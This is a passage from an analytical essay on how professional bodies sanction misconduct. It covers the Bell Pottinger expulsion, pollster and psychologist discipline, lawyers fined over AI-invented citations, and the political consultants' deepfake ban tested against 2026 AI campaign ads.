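The Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA), the British trade body, has firms as members, so it can expel an entire agency. In 2017 it expelled Bell Pottinger, a London firm co-founded by Tim Bell, Margaret Thatcher's former advertising adviser.

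In early 2016 Bell Pottinger began working for Oakbay, a company owned by the Gupta brothers, for a reported £100,000 a month. The Guptas were businessmen close to South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, and faced accusations of using the friendship to win contracts and influence appointments. The campaign's theme was "economic emancipation", and it directed public anger at white-owned business and away from the Guptas. Over the same period, investigative journalists found, more than 100 fake Twitter accounts attacked the family's critics and spread the phrase "white monopoly capital". It is less certain who ran these accounts than who devised the message.

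South African newspapers were reporting on the campaign by early 2017, and in April Bell Pottinger gave up the account. In late May journalists began publishing a large cache of leaked emails from the Guptas' companies, including some exchanged with Bell Pottinger. In early July the Democratic Alliance, South Africa's main opposition party, complained to the PRCA. Within days Bell Pottinger's chief executive, James Henderson, apologised, dismissed the partner in charge of the account and commissioned a review by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills.

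The PRCA heard the case in August. On 4 September it announced that Bell Pottinger had broken its professional charter and its code on lobbying, expelled the firm and barred it from reapplying for at least five years. Henderson had resigned the day before. In findings released on the day of the ruling, the law firm criticised managers for failing to scrutinise material that was potentially racially divisive. HSBC was among the clients that left, and Chime, which owned about a quarter of the firm, gave up its stake. Administrators took over on 12 September.

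### How much the expulsion added

Bell Pottinger survived three months of leaked emails but collapsed eight days after the PRCA expelled it, which makes the expulsion look decisive. An earlier scandal suggests the same. In 2011 undercover reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, posing as representatives of Uzbek interests, recorded the firm's executives boasting about their access to ministers and their skill at burying bad publicity online. The story made front pages, but the firm was not expelled and stayed in business for nearly six more years.

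However, the later scandal was much more serious. In 2011 the executives were talking to a fictitious client, whereas the later campaign was real and had inflamed racial tension in South Africa, where some of the firm's other clients did business. Clients with South African ties, including the luxury group Richemont, had left before the ruling. The law firm's report and the chief executive's resignation came within a day of the expulsion and would have been damaging without it.

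Bell Pottinger could still trade after its expulsion, but hesitant clients now had a formal finding from the firm's own peers and a date by which they had to explain why they were staying. The expulsion probably hastened a collapse that was already likely, and may have removed a small chance of survival. It had these effects only because the PRCA announced it. PRSA's old bylaws would have kept the ruling from clients such as HSBC.

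The PRCA also depended heavily on luck. The complainant was a political party with a strong motive to complain, and the evidence came from a leak outside the PRCA's control. A rival firm running the same campaign for a more careful client would have had little reason to expect expulsion.

### Manipulation for hire after 2017

Bell Pottinger's fate does not seem to have deterred the wider industry, as the available counts suggest that more firms sold covert campaigns afterwards. In January 2020 BuzzFeed News reported at least 27 online influence operations since 2011 that researchers or platforms had attributed at least partly to public relations or marketing firms, and 19 of them came to light in 2019 alone. A year later *Industrialized Disinformation*, by Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute, found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political actors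 in 48 countries and identified more than 65 firms that had offered the service since 2018.

Part of the increase must reflect better detection, since Facebook and Twitter only began publishing regular accounts of the networks they removed around 2018. The counts also cover the whole world, and most of the firms in them had probably never belonged to the PRCA. They are therefore good evidence against a general deterrent effect, but almost no evidence about British member firms, whose conduct nobody had measured before or after 2017.

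The effect of a public sanction also depends on the kind of firm. Banks and listed companies hired Bell Pottinger to make them look respectable, so they could not risk being associated with it after the ruling. In May 2019 Facebook banned Archimedes Group, an Israeli company that had used fake accounts to influence politics, mostly in Africa. A firm like that has no clients like HSBC to lose, and its next client may take the ban as proof that it can do the job.

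## How often pollsters, psychologists and lawyers are sanctioned

The PRCA could expel Bell Pottinger but could not stop it trading. Enforcement powers differ in other professions. Pollsters answer at most to a voluntary association, while practising psychologists also answer to a licensing board, and lawyers answer to a state's highest court. Recorded sanctions are least frequent for pollsters and most frequent for lawyers, with psychologists in between, but these differences reflect the enforcers' powers and habits as well as the members' conduct.

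### Three public findings against pollsters

Anyone may complain to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) about any pollster, member or not. Under AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations*, the head of the standards committee first decides, with a colleague's agreement, whether a complaint deserves action. If AAPOR's council votes to investigate, three to five members examine the evidence anonymously and recommend an outcome. The council can censure the pollster privately or publicly. It can also suspend or expel members, but it can only censure non-members.

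AAPOR keeps the files confidential. After a private censure, it tells the complainant only that it has decided not to take public action, and it says the same when it drops a case. The complainant may therefore never learn whether AAPOR punished the breach.

AAPOR's three well-known public findings all concerned refusals to disclose survey methods. One (AAPOR 1997) was against Frank Luntz, who had claimed that at least 60% of the public favoured each element of the Republicans' "Contract with America". For about a year he ignored requests for basic facts such as the wording of his questions, then supplied some on condition that AAPOR keep them secret. Another, in February 2009, was against Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University over a survey, published in the *Lancet* in 2006, that estimated deaths in Iraq after the invasion.

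The third finding, later in 2009, was against Strategic Vision, a firm that had polled the 2008 presidential primaries in New Hampshire and Wisconsin. For more than a year AAPOR could not find out who had sponsored the polls or how the firm had identified likely voters. Of the 21 organisations in its inquiry, only this one failed to disclose enough. The finding carried no penalty because nobody at the firm belonged to AAPOR, HuffPost noted. The firm's chief executive, David Johnson, said he had supplied the information and threatened to sue. In Research Live's *Strategic Vision chief vows legal action over AAPOR rap*, he compared the ruling to a private club enforcing its dress code on a public golf course. About six months later, the firm was publishing statewide polls again (Research Live, 2010).

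Dividing these three findings by AAPOR's membership, which was over 1,400 in 1997 and 1,985 in 2026, would not give the chance that a member is punished, because Luntz and Strategic Vision were not members. There is also no yearly figure to use. AAPOR's *2025–2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the year's work on standards but does not give a count of complaints or censures.

### Push polls

AAPOR and its members have campaigned for decades against push polls, which are attack calls posing as surveys. In May 1996, 31 leading pollsters wrote to the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) to condemn push polls, and the AAPC board agreed that they violated its code. AAPC's *Statement on Push Polling* gives the pollsters' criteria for telling the two apart. A real survey interviews a random sample, typically of 300 to 1,000 people, for at least five minutes each, while a push poll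 tries to reach as many voters as possible and spends 30 to 60 seconds on each.

The pollsters added that, to their knowledge, no legitimate polling firm ran push polls. If they were right, the ban took no business from them. They also had a selfish reason to support it, since hostility to these calls makes people less willing to answer real surveys, as AAPOR (2022) points out in a statement first issued in 2007. The firms that made the calls were selling telemarketing and had no reputation as pollsters to protect.

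Campaigns accused of push polling can also plausibly say they were running a "message test". Campaigns often commission these tests, which put negative claims about an opponent to a sample of voters, to learn which attacks work. AAPOR lists signs that distinguish the two, such as the number of calls and whether the interviewer asks for the respondent's age and education, but acknowledges exceptions. It has investigated complaints about suspected push polls, though its statement does not give the number of cases or their outcomes. Without a count of push-poll calls, nobody can tell whether three decades of condemnation have made them rarer.

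### Rewarding disclosure

In October 2014 AAPOR opened a scheme that rewards polling organisations for disclosing their methods. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, an organisation that wants to join signs a pledge and submits two of its reports, and two reviewers check whether they disclose the required details of method. If any are missing, the organisation can correct the reports and resubmit them. Members may use the scheme's logo in their advertising and must submit two recent reports every two years. Joining has been free since 2017.

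AAPOR's Transparency Initiative avoids some of the problems that Edelman found with TRUSTe's privacy seal, since AAPOR earns no fee for admitting a doubtful applicant. It should also be less attractive to untrustworthy firms, because joining is easiest for pollsters that already disclose their methods, and one with something to hide would have to publish it. The checks are light, though, because applicants choose which reports to submit, AAPOR keeps the submissions confidential, and it does not judge the quality of the methods.

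Membership of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative fell from close to 100 in November 2022, according to its *Transparency Initiative Update* (2022), to 84 by mid-2026, even though four organisations had joined in the previous year. AAPOR completed 37 two-yearly reviews that year but does not publish how many members passed at the first attempt. That figure would give a rough compliance rate, though it would not measure the scheme's effect.

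### Invented polls and artificial respondents

In August 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a poll as evidence that her re-election campaign was gaining momentum. Its publisher, Median Strategies, which had no connection to AAPOR's scheme, then admitted inventing that poll and at least two others (AP, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, 2026). AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and advised journalists to ask about methods.

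That advice would not have exposed the second organisation, Wedgewood Polls. It appeared in June, and *The New York Times* and the analyst Nate Silver included its results in their published averages. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the *Times* had first asked who the pollsters were, how they drew their samples and who paid them, and had received answers. The polling website FiftyPlusOne had done the same, and *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that it had also confirmed one named pollster's earlier experience in the industry. On 20 October FiftyPlusOne put further questions to the firm, and the firm announced publicly that almost all its data was false. It called the project an experiment in how little scrutiny a fake pollster would face.

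By then it may have done some harm. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for governor of Michigan, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits. She later left the race.

AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication the next day, but its formal procedure would have been too slow to help. If each step took the full time allowed, a case would last 198 days, plus any wait for the council to meet, and Wedgewood lasted less than five months. Aggregators, which combine many firms' polls into averages, can act faster and deny a new pollster the attention it wants. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned another firm, The Public Sentiment Institute, after it admitted inventing some respondents' voting choices.

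AAPOR has also written rules for AI-generated survey responses. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which 96% of voting members approved, specifies that these responses do not come from "participants". Researchers must label them, explain how they produced them and avoid calling the result a poll or survey. Unlike PRSA's AI guide, the code requires this whether or not the practitioner thinks the audience would care. Aggregators may again give the rule more force than AAPOR can. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) announced that the site would exclude polls of simulated people, having just come across one from The Public Sentiment Institute.

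### Psychologists

The American Psychological Association (APA) can expel members, and its ethics committee judges complaints against them. According to APA's *EC Call for Nominations 2027-2029*, the committee is also expanding its work in consultation and education. APA lets only current members read its notice of expulsions and of resignations by people under investigation, so patients cannot check it when choosing a therapist.

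The APA's ethics code gets most of its force from regulators outside the association. Under a draft revision (APA, 2024), the ethics committee or any regulatory body that adopts the standards can enforce them. Psychologists who treat patients generally need a licence, and a licensing board can take it away.

ASPPB (2026), a report by an association of 66 American and Canadian psychology boards, lists 158 disciplinary actions in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 138 in 2023. Twelve of the 2025 actions included the loss of a licence. If the boards license 100,000 to 150,000 psychologists, which is a guess, they disciplined 0.11% to 0.16% of them in 2025. The counts change after publication, according to ASPPB's *Disciplinary Statistics*. The running total since 1974 rose by 276 between the reports of January 2025 and February 2026, so boards must have reported more than 100 older actions late.

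These numbers do not measure deception. ASPPB (2025) lists failure to meet requirements such as continuing education as the most common reason for discipline in 2024, with 13 cases. Sexual misconduct accounted for five. A board that checked continuing education more strictly would raise its sanction rate without uncovering any serious wrongdoing.

Boards also differ in severity. *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions* covers about 65 psychologists disciplined by Kentucky's board over 23 years. The state had 785 licensed psychologists in 2018, so the board disciplined roughly 0.36% of them a year, at least twice the estimated rate for all boards. Kentucky's psychologists may have behaved worse, but the study's title suggests that the board was harsher.

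In an August 2018 letter, about 50 psychologists asked APA to condemn colleagues who help technology companies design games and social media that keep children hooked, a practice that none of these procedures was likely to reach. APA seems never to have issued such a condemnation. Its later publications on the subject, including a 2023 health advisory on adolescents' use of social media, focused more on the products and on what parents and companies should do than on the duties of psychologists who work on those products.

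A sanction would have been difficult to impose in any case. A psychologist who designs a game usually needs neither a licence nor APA membership. The children who play it are not patients and are unlikely to know that a psychologist was involved, so there is rarely anyone to complain. APA's 2024 draft does include a section on technology that applies to psychologists in any kind of work. A member at a games company could cite it when refusing a task, as Luegenbiehl and Davis hoped engineers would cite their own codes.

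### Lawyers

American lawyers face the strongest enforcement of the three professions, since a state agency investigates complaints and the state's highest court can suspend or disbar them. States publish suspensions and disbarments, though many also issue private warnings for minor breaches. States publicly disciplined roughly 2,900 lawyers in 2018, about a quarter of 1% of those with active licences, according to the American Bar Association.

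| Enforcer | Heaviest penalty | Annual count | Approximate base | Annual rate | Findings public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | Expulsion of members, public censure of others | None published | Unclear, since it can censure anyone | Unknown | Only if its council chooses |
| Psychology boards | Loss of licence | 158 actions in 2025 | 100,000 to 150,000 licensees (a guess) | 0.11–0.16% | Yearly totals are public |
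| State lawyer discipline | Disbarment | About 2,900 lawyers in 2018 | 1.2 million active licences | About 0.25% | Yes, except private warnings |

Lawyers may have the highest rate because their victims are the best placed to complain. A client whose lawyer takes the settlement money knows who did it, has lost something definite and can write to a state agency whose job is to investigate. Readers of a fake poll don't know who faked it, what they lost or where to complain. For comparison, the Public Relations Society of America formally sanctioned 11 members in 50 years.

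### Citations that AI invented

Lawyers' use of chatbots shows how a profession with real penalties responds to a new source of false statements. When ChatGPT appeared, lawyers' codes already required competence and honesty towards the court. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline. Their brief had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the case, so few American lawyers can have missed it.

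People kept relying on material invented by AI in court cases even as courts raised the penalties. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had done this. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 that November. In May 2025, a judicial officer in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. In July, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not been enough.

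Cases could have risen even if penalties made lawyers more careful, because the number of cases also depends on how many filings people draft with AI and how often somebody notices an invented citation. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI-drafted filings tripled and the chance of detection doubled because judges and opponents had learned to check. Cases would rise sixfold if lawyers were as careless as before, so a fourfold rise would mean that the error rate per filing had fallen by a third. Charlotin's database also covers many countries and includes many people who represented themselves. These people have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of the New York case.

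Penalties may also be a poor remedy for negligence. A lawyer who fails to check a citation is saving time, not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that checking a brief takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, so skipping it saves $600. If one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case and courts catch half of those, the chance of punishment is one in 100. A $5,000 fine then has an expected cost of $50, and the loss would have to exceed $60,000 for checking to be in the lawyer's own interest. Embarrassment and a lost case add to the penalty. But a lawyer who thinks that the tool never invents cases will put the chance of punishment at zero, so no fine can deter that lawyer, though a warning about the tool can.

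Judges have mostly treated lying to the court about a mistake, which a lawyer knows is wrong, more severely than the mistake itself. In the New York case, Castel based the fine on the lawyers' bad faith, including their standing by the decisions after the airline's lawyers could not find them. In 2024 another judge in the same court, Jesse Furman, declined to sanction one of the lawyers of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former fixer, over three citations that Cohen had obtained from Google's chatbot, finding the lawyer negligent but not dishonest. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill lost his licence for 90 days in 2023 after he blamed an intern for citations that he had taken from ChatGPT.

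A single total of AI cases counts careless and dishonest conduct together, along with both court fines and professional discipline. Most of the court penalties do not appear in the bar's figures, because a judge can fine a lawyer without the disciplinary agency acting.

### What the counts can bear

A sanction count gives a minimum. In 2025, a psychology board found conduct it considered worth punishing at least 158 times. The reasons given show what enforcers look for, and a public list lets clients avoid the people on it. Where independent evidence shows frequent breaches, a long run of zeros or the lack of a published count means that either nobody reports breaches or s, the chance that a report leads to a sanction, is close to zero.

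As with PRSA's short list, though, a count of sanctions doesn't show whether penalties deter misconduct or the committee is simply inactive. Legal citations are unusually easy to test for this, because anyone can check whether a cited decision exists. Researchers could compare random samples of briefs filed before and after a court announced a heavy penalty with briefs from courts that had announced none. Nobody can check push polls this way, because the calls leave no public record to sample.

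## Political consultants and the ban on deepfakes

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) adopted a ban on deepfakes in 2023. Campaign ads are a useful test of the ban because, unlike push-poll calls, they leave a public record that anyone can check against the rule. The ban is strict as written, but campaigns and their allies ran AI-generated scenes of their opponents in at least six prominent midterm races in 2026. The AAPC's confidentiality rules keep outsiders from learning whether it disciplined anyone for these ads.

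### What the AAPC banned

In April 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), 32 consultants divided evenly between the two parties, voted unanimously to condemn deepfakes in political campaigns. The AAPC published the policy on 3 May. Eight days earlier, the Republican National Committee had responded to Joe Biden's reelection announcement with an ad made of AI-generated pictures of his imagined second term, including boarded-up shops and soldiers in San Francisco.

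AAPC (2023) reasoned that its code already condemned false and misleading statements and that a deepfake is a deception, so the board did not write a new rule. It defined deepfakes as computer-generated video, stills or audio derived from a person's likeness, voice or image and "so near realistic that it is intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions" about a candidate, party or issue. This wording conflates realism with intent, although a clip can be lifelike without being meant to fool anyone. The definition also leaves out realistic scenes without an identifiable person, so the boarded-up shops would not have counted as a deepfake.

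The AAPC told members that a warning or disclaimer would not exempt a deepfake from its ban, which also covers uses outside advertising. This policy is stricter than the Public Relations Society of America's AI guide, which lets practitioners judge whether an audience would care, and most state laws on deepfakes, which only require a label. The AAPC gave no reason, but people can easily crop out a label when they repost a clip.

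The exception for satire is narrow. In the AAPC's view, the audience for satire is "in on the joke", so a deepfake as it defines the term cannot be satire. The association promised to stand by members who joke with "truthful and accurate images and quotes". A crude cartoon of an opponent is neither accurate nor deceptive. It is presumably allowed because it isn't realistic.

In its press release, AAPC (2023) also made deepfake ads ineligible for its annual awards, the Pollies. This is the only penalty that doesn't require a complaint, but a consultant can avoid it by not entering the ad. The association also urged media companies and platforms to refuse such ads, which could matter more. Federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor a candidate's own ads, but they may refuse ads from outside groups. Those groups paid for 77% of the advertising in the Texas Senate race in the two weeks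 to 11 October 2026, according to *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign ads. Stations could therefore legally have refused many of the ads they ran.

### How a complaint works

Every member must sign the code each year, and it binds only active members. But anyone may complain about a member, and the AAPC's ethics committee can also take up a case based on public information. Complainants must file within 180 days of when they knew, or should have known, about the conduct. They must name which of the code's ten provisions the member allegedly broke, and the committee rules only on those. It generally does not ask for more evidence because, according to the AAPC, the association "is not an investigative body".

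The AAPC does not investigate, but it can still judge a deepfake because the ad itself is most of the evidence. Finding out who made the ad is much harder. The ad names the campaign or group that paid for it, not the consultants who made it. Campaigns' spending reports list the firms they pay, but a firm may hand the production to somebody else. Complainants have no case unless they can connect the ad to an AAPC member themselves.

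The AAPC's penalties include reprimand, censure and the loss of awards or leadership posts. It can suspend or expel members for serious or repeated breaches. It describes discipline as primarily educational, does not answer questions about cases, and publishes outcomes only when it chooses to. There is no well-known case of it disciplining a member over a deepfake. That is weak evidence of inaction, because the committee may have reprimanded members privately, or no member may have made a deepfake.

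Complaints also come too late to help the candidate. Someone who saw an ad on 11 October 2026 has until 9 April 2027 to complain, five months after the election, and the published procedure has no faster process for an ad that is still running. In the deterrence condition, r is low because authorship is hard to establish, and L is close to zero for any reprimand that stays private.

### The Biden robocall

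On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted the next month that he had commissioned the call. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer said he wanted to frighten people into regulating AI. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call.

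Kramer's call met every part of the AAPC's definition, and the ban explicitly extends beyond advertising. It is unclear whether he was a member. The code applied to him only if he was, and even then expulsion would have been minor compared with the legal consequences he faced. The FCC fined him $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate.

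Even these penalties were less certain than they looked. The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller ID, not for imitating Biden. A jury acquitted him of all the criminal charges in June 2025, and he said he would not pay the fine. If his account of his motive is true, he also wanted the publicity that most consultants would dread, so exposure, the q × R in the deterrence condition, was part of his gain.

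Regulators and companies reacted quickly. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls covered AI-generated voices, and large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI in elections. Neither step dealt with campaigns' own television or online ads.

### Counting AI ads in 2026

In 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project began counting political ads generated or enhanced with AI. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for fakes as they coded other ads. Their first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was 33 ads, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April. Later figures appear in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million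 on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Count | AI ads | Estimated spending | Share of ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

The last row comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item that credits Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute. The figure may or may not continue Wesleyan's series. Deck adds that the total was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That would put the 2024 figure at about $62,000 or less, which probably reflects how few people were looking for AI ads then more than how many there were.

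The share of ads without a disclaimer seems to rise through the year, but part of the rise may come from the counting method. The May count relied on disclaimers, news reports and obvious deepfakes, because Wesleyan's coders had only just begun checking ads themselves. By September they were also identifying undeclared AI visuals. Ads without a disclaimer are still harder to find, so their true share is probably higher than 70%.

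Sponsors who left out the disclaimer also spent more per ad. In September, ads without it made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, averaging roughly $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for ads that carried it.

None of this measures how often consultants break the AAPC's code. The code bans deepfakes even when they are labelled, but it does not require a label on an ordinary AI-generated ad, so an unlabelled picture of an imaginary factory may not break it. Wesleyan's coders distinguish deepfakes from other AI visuals when they search, but their published totals combine the two.

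### Which ads would break the rule

The Senate Republicans' campaign committee provided a good test case with its video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. A lifelike imitation of Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute and reads out posts from X. Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, quoted an expert who called it "hyper-realistic" despite a slight mismatch between sound and picture. PolitiFact confirmed that Talarico had written the posts but had never recorded himself reading them.

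Two parts of the AAPC's definition plainly apply, since the video is derived from his likeness and voice and is close to lifelike. The committee included an AI label, but it was easy to miss, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Under the AAPC's policy, even a prominent label would not have excused the video.

Intent is harder to judge. The committee could argue that it misled nobody about Talarico's views, since the words were his. But it could have put the posts on screen or had an actor read them, as makers of attack ads did long before AI. The imitation added only the false impression that Talarico had said these things to a camera. Satire is a weak defence, because the AAPC's protection for jokes requires accurate images as well as accurate quotes. The video probably breaks the rule, but the code binds only AAPC members, so it would apply to any member consultants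 who worked on the video and not to the committee.

Solender describes other ads from the autumn. The verdicts in this table come from reading the AAPC's text and are not rulings by its ethics committee.

| Sponsor and target | What the ad shows | AI label | Under the AAPC's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front Line Action on Abdul El-Sayed (Michigan) | A fabricated family photo, and a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken | Probably a breach, whatever the label |
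| Senate Leadership Fund on Jon Ossoff (Georgia) | Ossoff receiving beauty treatments | None | Depends on whether viewers see a joke |
| Stacy Garrity on Josh Shapiro (Pennsylvania) | Shapiro discussing policy in invented words | The fake Shapiro says AI made the ad | Unclear, since he announces the trick but the quotes are false |
| Ken Paxton on Talarico (Texas) | Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and misquoting Genesis | Not reported | Depends on whether viewers see a joke |
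| Bruce Blakeman on Kathy Hochul (New York) | A Tooth Fairy who has run out of cash | Not reported | Not a deepfake, since it imitates no real person |

The policy leaves much to judgement, as the ads in the middle of the table show. Viewers might take the Ossoff ad as mockery of his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, or as real footage of him. The AAPC could settle such questions by publishing its rulings, with names removed if necessary. Members would then learn where the line is, which would serve the AAPC's stated aim of educating them through discipline.

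### Why 2024 was quiet and 2026 was not

The AAPC's ban was in force both throughout the 2024 campaign, when American campaigns made little use of deepfakes, and in 2026, when that restraint disappeared. Something other than the code must have changed, although the ban's supporters could take the restraint in 2024 as a sign of its success.

Fear of embarrassment is one possible explanation. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. This pressure comes from outside exposure, and it weakens as soon as a few prominent campaigns use the technique without visible consequences. The tools also improved a great deal in those two years, so campaigns had more to gain from using them.

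The split between the parties is also evidence against the code being the main restraint. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads in Wesleyan's September count and Democrats 11%, although the AAPC's rule is the same for consultants of both parties. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats had, with few exceptions, not used AI in ads, and that many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. Party culture and clients' wishes explain the gap better than a shared code does, unless the AAPC's members are mostly Democrats or Democrats take its code much more seriously than Republicans do.

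Consultants' opinions differ less by party than the ads do. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican, 11% of Democratic and 6% of nonpartisan consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not tell the public. The question was not about deepfakes, and an AI-made ad without a label can comply with the AAPC's code. Still, most consultants in both parties seem to have stricter views on disclosure than the ads suggest. This could be because clients decide whether to disclose, or because a minority of consultants make most of the ads.

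The same survey found that 65% of consultants ranked misleading deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI. This shows that they recognise the problem, but not that they know or follow the rule. It would be more useful to ask members whether they have read the 2023 policy and whether they have ever refused a job because of it.

It is also unclear whether the ads won votes. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his race. One victory proves little, since he might have won by more without the ads. The consultant earns the fee whether or not the ad works. Campaigns paid for AI ads before anybody knew whether they worked, whereas broadcasters dropped subliminal messages when advertisers had little reason to pay for them.

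Measuring the code's effect would require knowing how many deepfakes AAPC members made and how many they would have made without the code. No one has either number, and the second cannot be observed. Researchers could estimate the first by matching the firms in campaigns' spending reports with the AAPC's membership list, if the association shared it. They could then compare member and non-member firms working for the same party in the same state. A lower rate of deepfakes among members would be the first real evidence that the code restrains them, though it could also mean that scrupulous firms are more likely to join.

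In 2024 the AAPC's foundation helped New York University and the University of North Carolina set up the AI Political Archive, a public catalogue of campaign material made with generative AI. Anyone can submit an example, and users can sort the entries by type of disclosure. The archive would be a convenient source of cases for the ethics committee, which may act on public information.

### The case against a federal rule

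In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters and cable companies to disclose AI-generated content in political ads. The AAPC opposed the proposal in a letter that restated its ban on deepfakes and then gave four objections (AAPC, 2024).

The AAPC first argued that the FCC had defined AI-generated content too broadly. A campaign that used an AI tool to touch up its candidate's hair colour would need a disclaimer, while a rival that smeared the candidate with misleading stock footage would not. The AAPC also objected that the rule would cover television but not YouTube or TikTok, so viewers might assume that an unlabelled ad online was genuine. It further complained that an AI announcement of about four seconds, added to the statement in which candidates approve their ads, would use up nearly eight seconds of a thirty-second spot. Finally, it argued that Congress had never given the FCC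 the power to make such a rule.

The hair-colour example is a fair criticism of the FCC's wording. But the AAPC already had a narrower definition, limited to realistic imitations that mislead voters, and it did not suggest that the FCC adopt it. The objection about airtime is weaker, since a written label on the screen takes no extra time. The point about online ads has some merit, but it supports a wider rule as much as it supports having no rule.

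On 19 September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, declined to write a rule of its own. Three commissioners voted against a rule, one voted for it and two abstained. The FEC instead issued guidance that an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another campaign applies whatever the technology. The ban would cover a fake message presented as an opponent's, but probably not an attack ad that names its real sponsor. The guidance has no force of law either, and there was still no federal law specifically on AI political ads in October 2026.

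The AAPC believes that labels do not cure deception, so it can reasonably object to a rule that relies on them. But the ban it prefers binds only its own members and leaves everyone else free to use deepfakes. Its argument also resembles the broadcasters' position in 1958, when a voluntary promise may have made a law on subliminal advertising look less necessary.

By October 2025, the association had published a guide to help members comply with state deepfake laws. It includes a free summary and a members-only chart of each state's disclaimer rules and penalties. AAPC (2025) said that 86% of consultants had used AI and presented the guide as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect voters' trust. Some of the summary's advice on disclosure and consent is useful for material that the code allows, such as an AI version of a candidate who has agreed to it. But a member who reads only the guide could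 conclude that a properly labelled deepfake is acceptable, even though the AAPC's policy forbids it.

### What state laws changed

The AAPC counted 26 states with rules on AI or digital technology in campaigns in October 2025. A year later, Solender counted 31, of which four prohibited certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 required some form of disclosure. The two counts may use different definitions. Most of these laws forbid less than the AAPC's ban, since they allow deepfakes that are labeled, but they apply to everyone and carry legal penalties.

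Two of the ads in the table are consistent with disclosure laws working. Georgia does not require a disclosure, and the Senate Leadership Fund did not include one in its ads about Ossoff. Michigan passed a disclosure law in 2023, and Front Line Action disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud in the El-Sayed ad. But different groups sponsored the ads, and two ads are very little evidence. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads without a disclosure. As co-directors of the Wesleyan project, they are well placed to test this by comparing disclosure rates in states with and without a requirement. The best comparison would follow national groups that advertise in both kinds of state, to control for each group's own habits.

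Even if the laws lead to labels, they may not reduce the number of deepfakes. The El-Sayed ad complied with a disclosure requirement and still showed him in a fabricated family photo.

Laws that go further have met other obstacles. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Senate Republicans released their Talarico video months before the election, outside that period. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued on free-speech grounds.

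In 2026, New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by the Republican campaign for governor, alleging that it lacked the required "materially deceptive" label. The Republican replied that the ad was satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). An AAPC member could offer the same defence to the ethics committee, but in the New York case the complaint, the reply and the campaign's name are all public.

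## Advertising review boards in the United States and Britain

The political consultants' association keeps its cases confidential and has no power over consultants who never joined. Advertisers in the United States and Britain face stronger self-regulation. Review boards in both countries rule on any company's ads, publish their decisions and refer unresolved cases to a public authority. This enforcement seems to have a considerable effect when large American companies challenge each other's ads. It has much less effect on influencer advertising, where the British board found in 2024 that more than two in five ads did not clearly disclose that they were ads.

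### One American challenge, step by step

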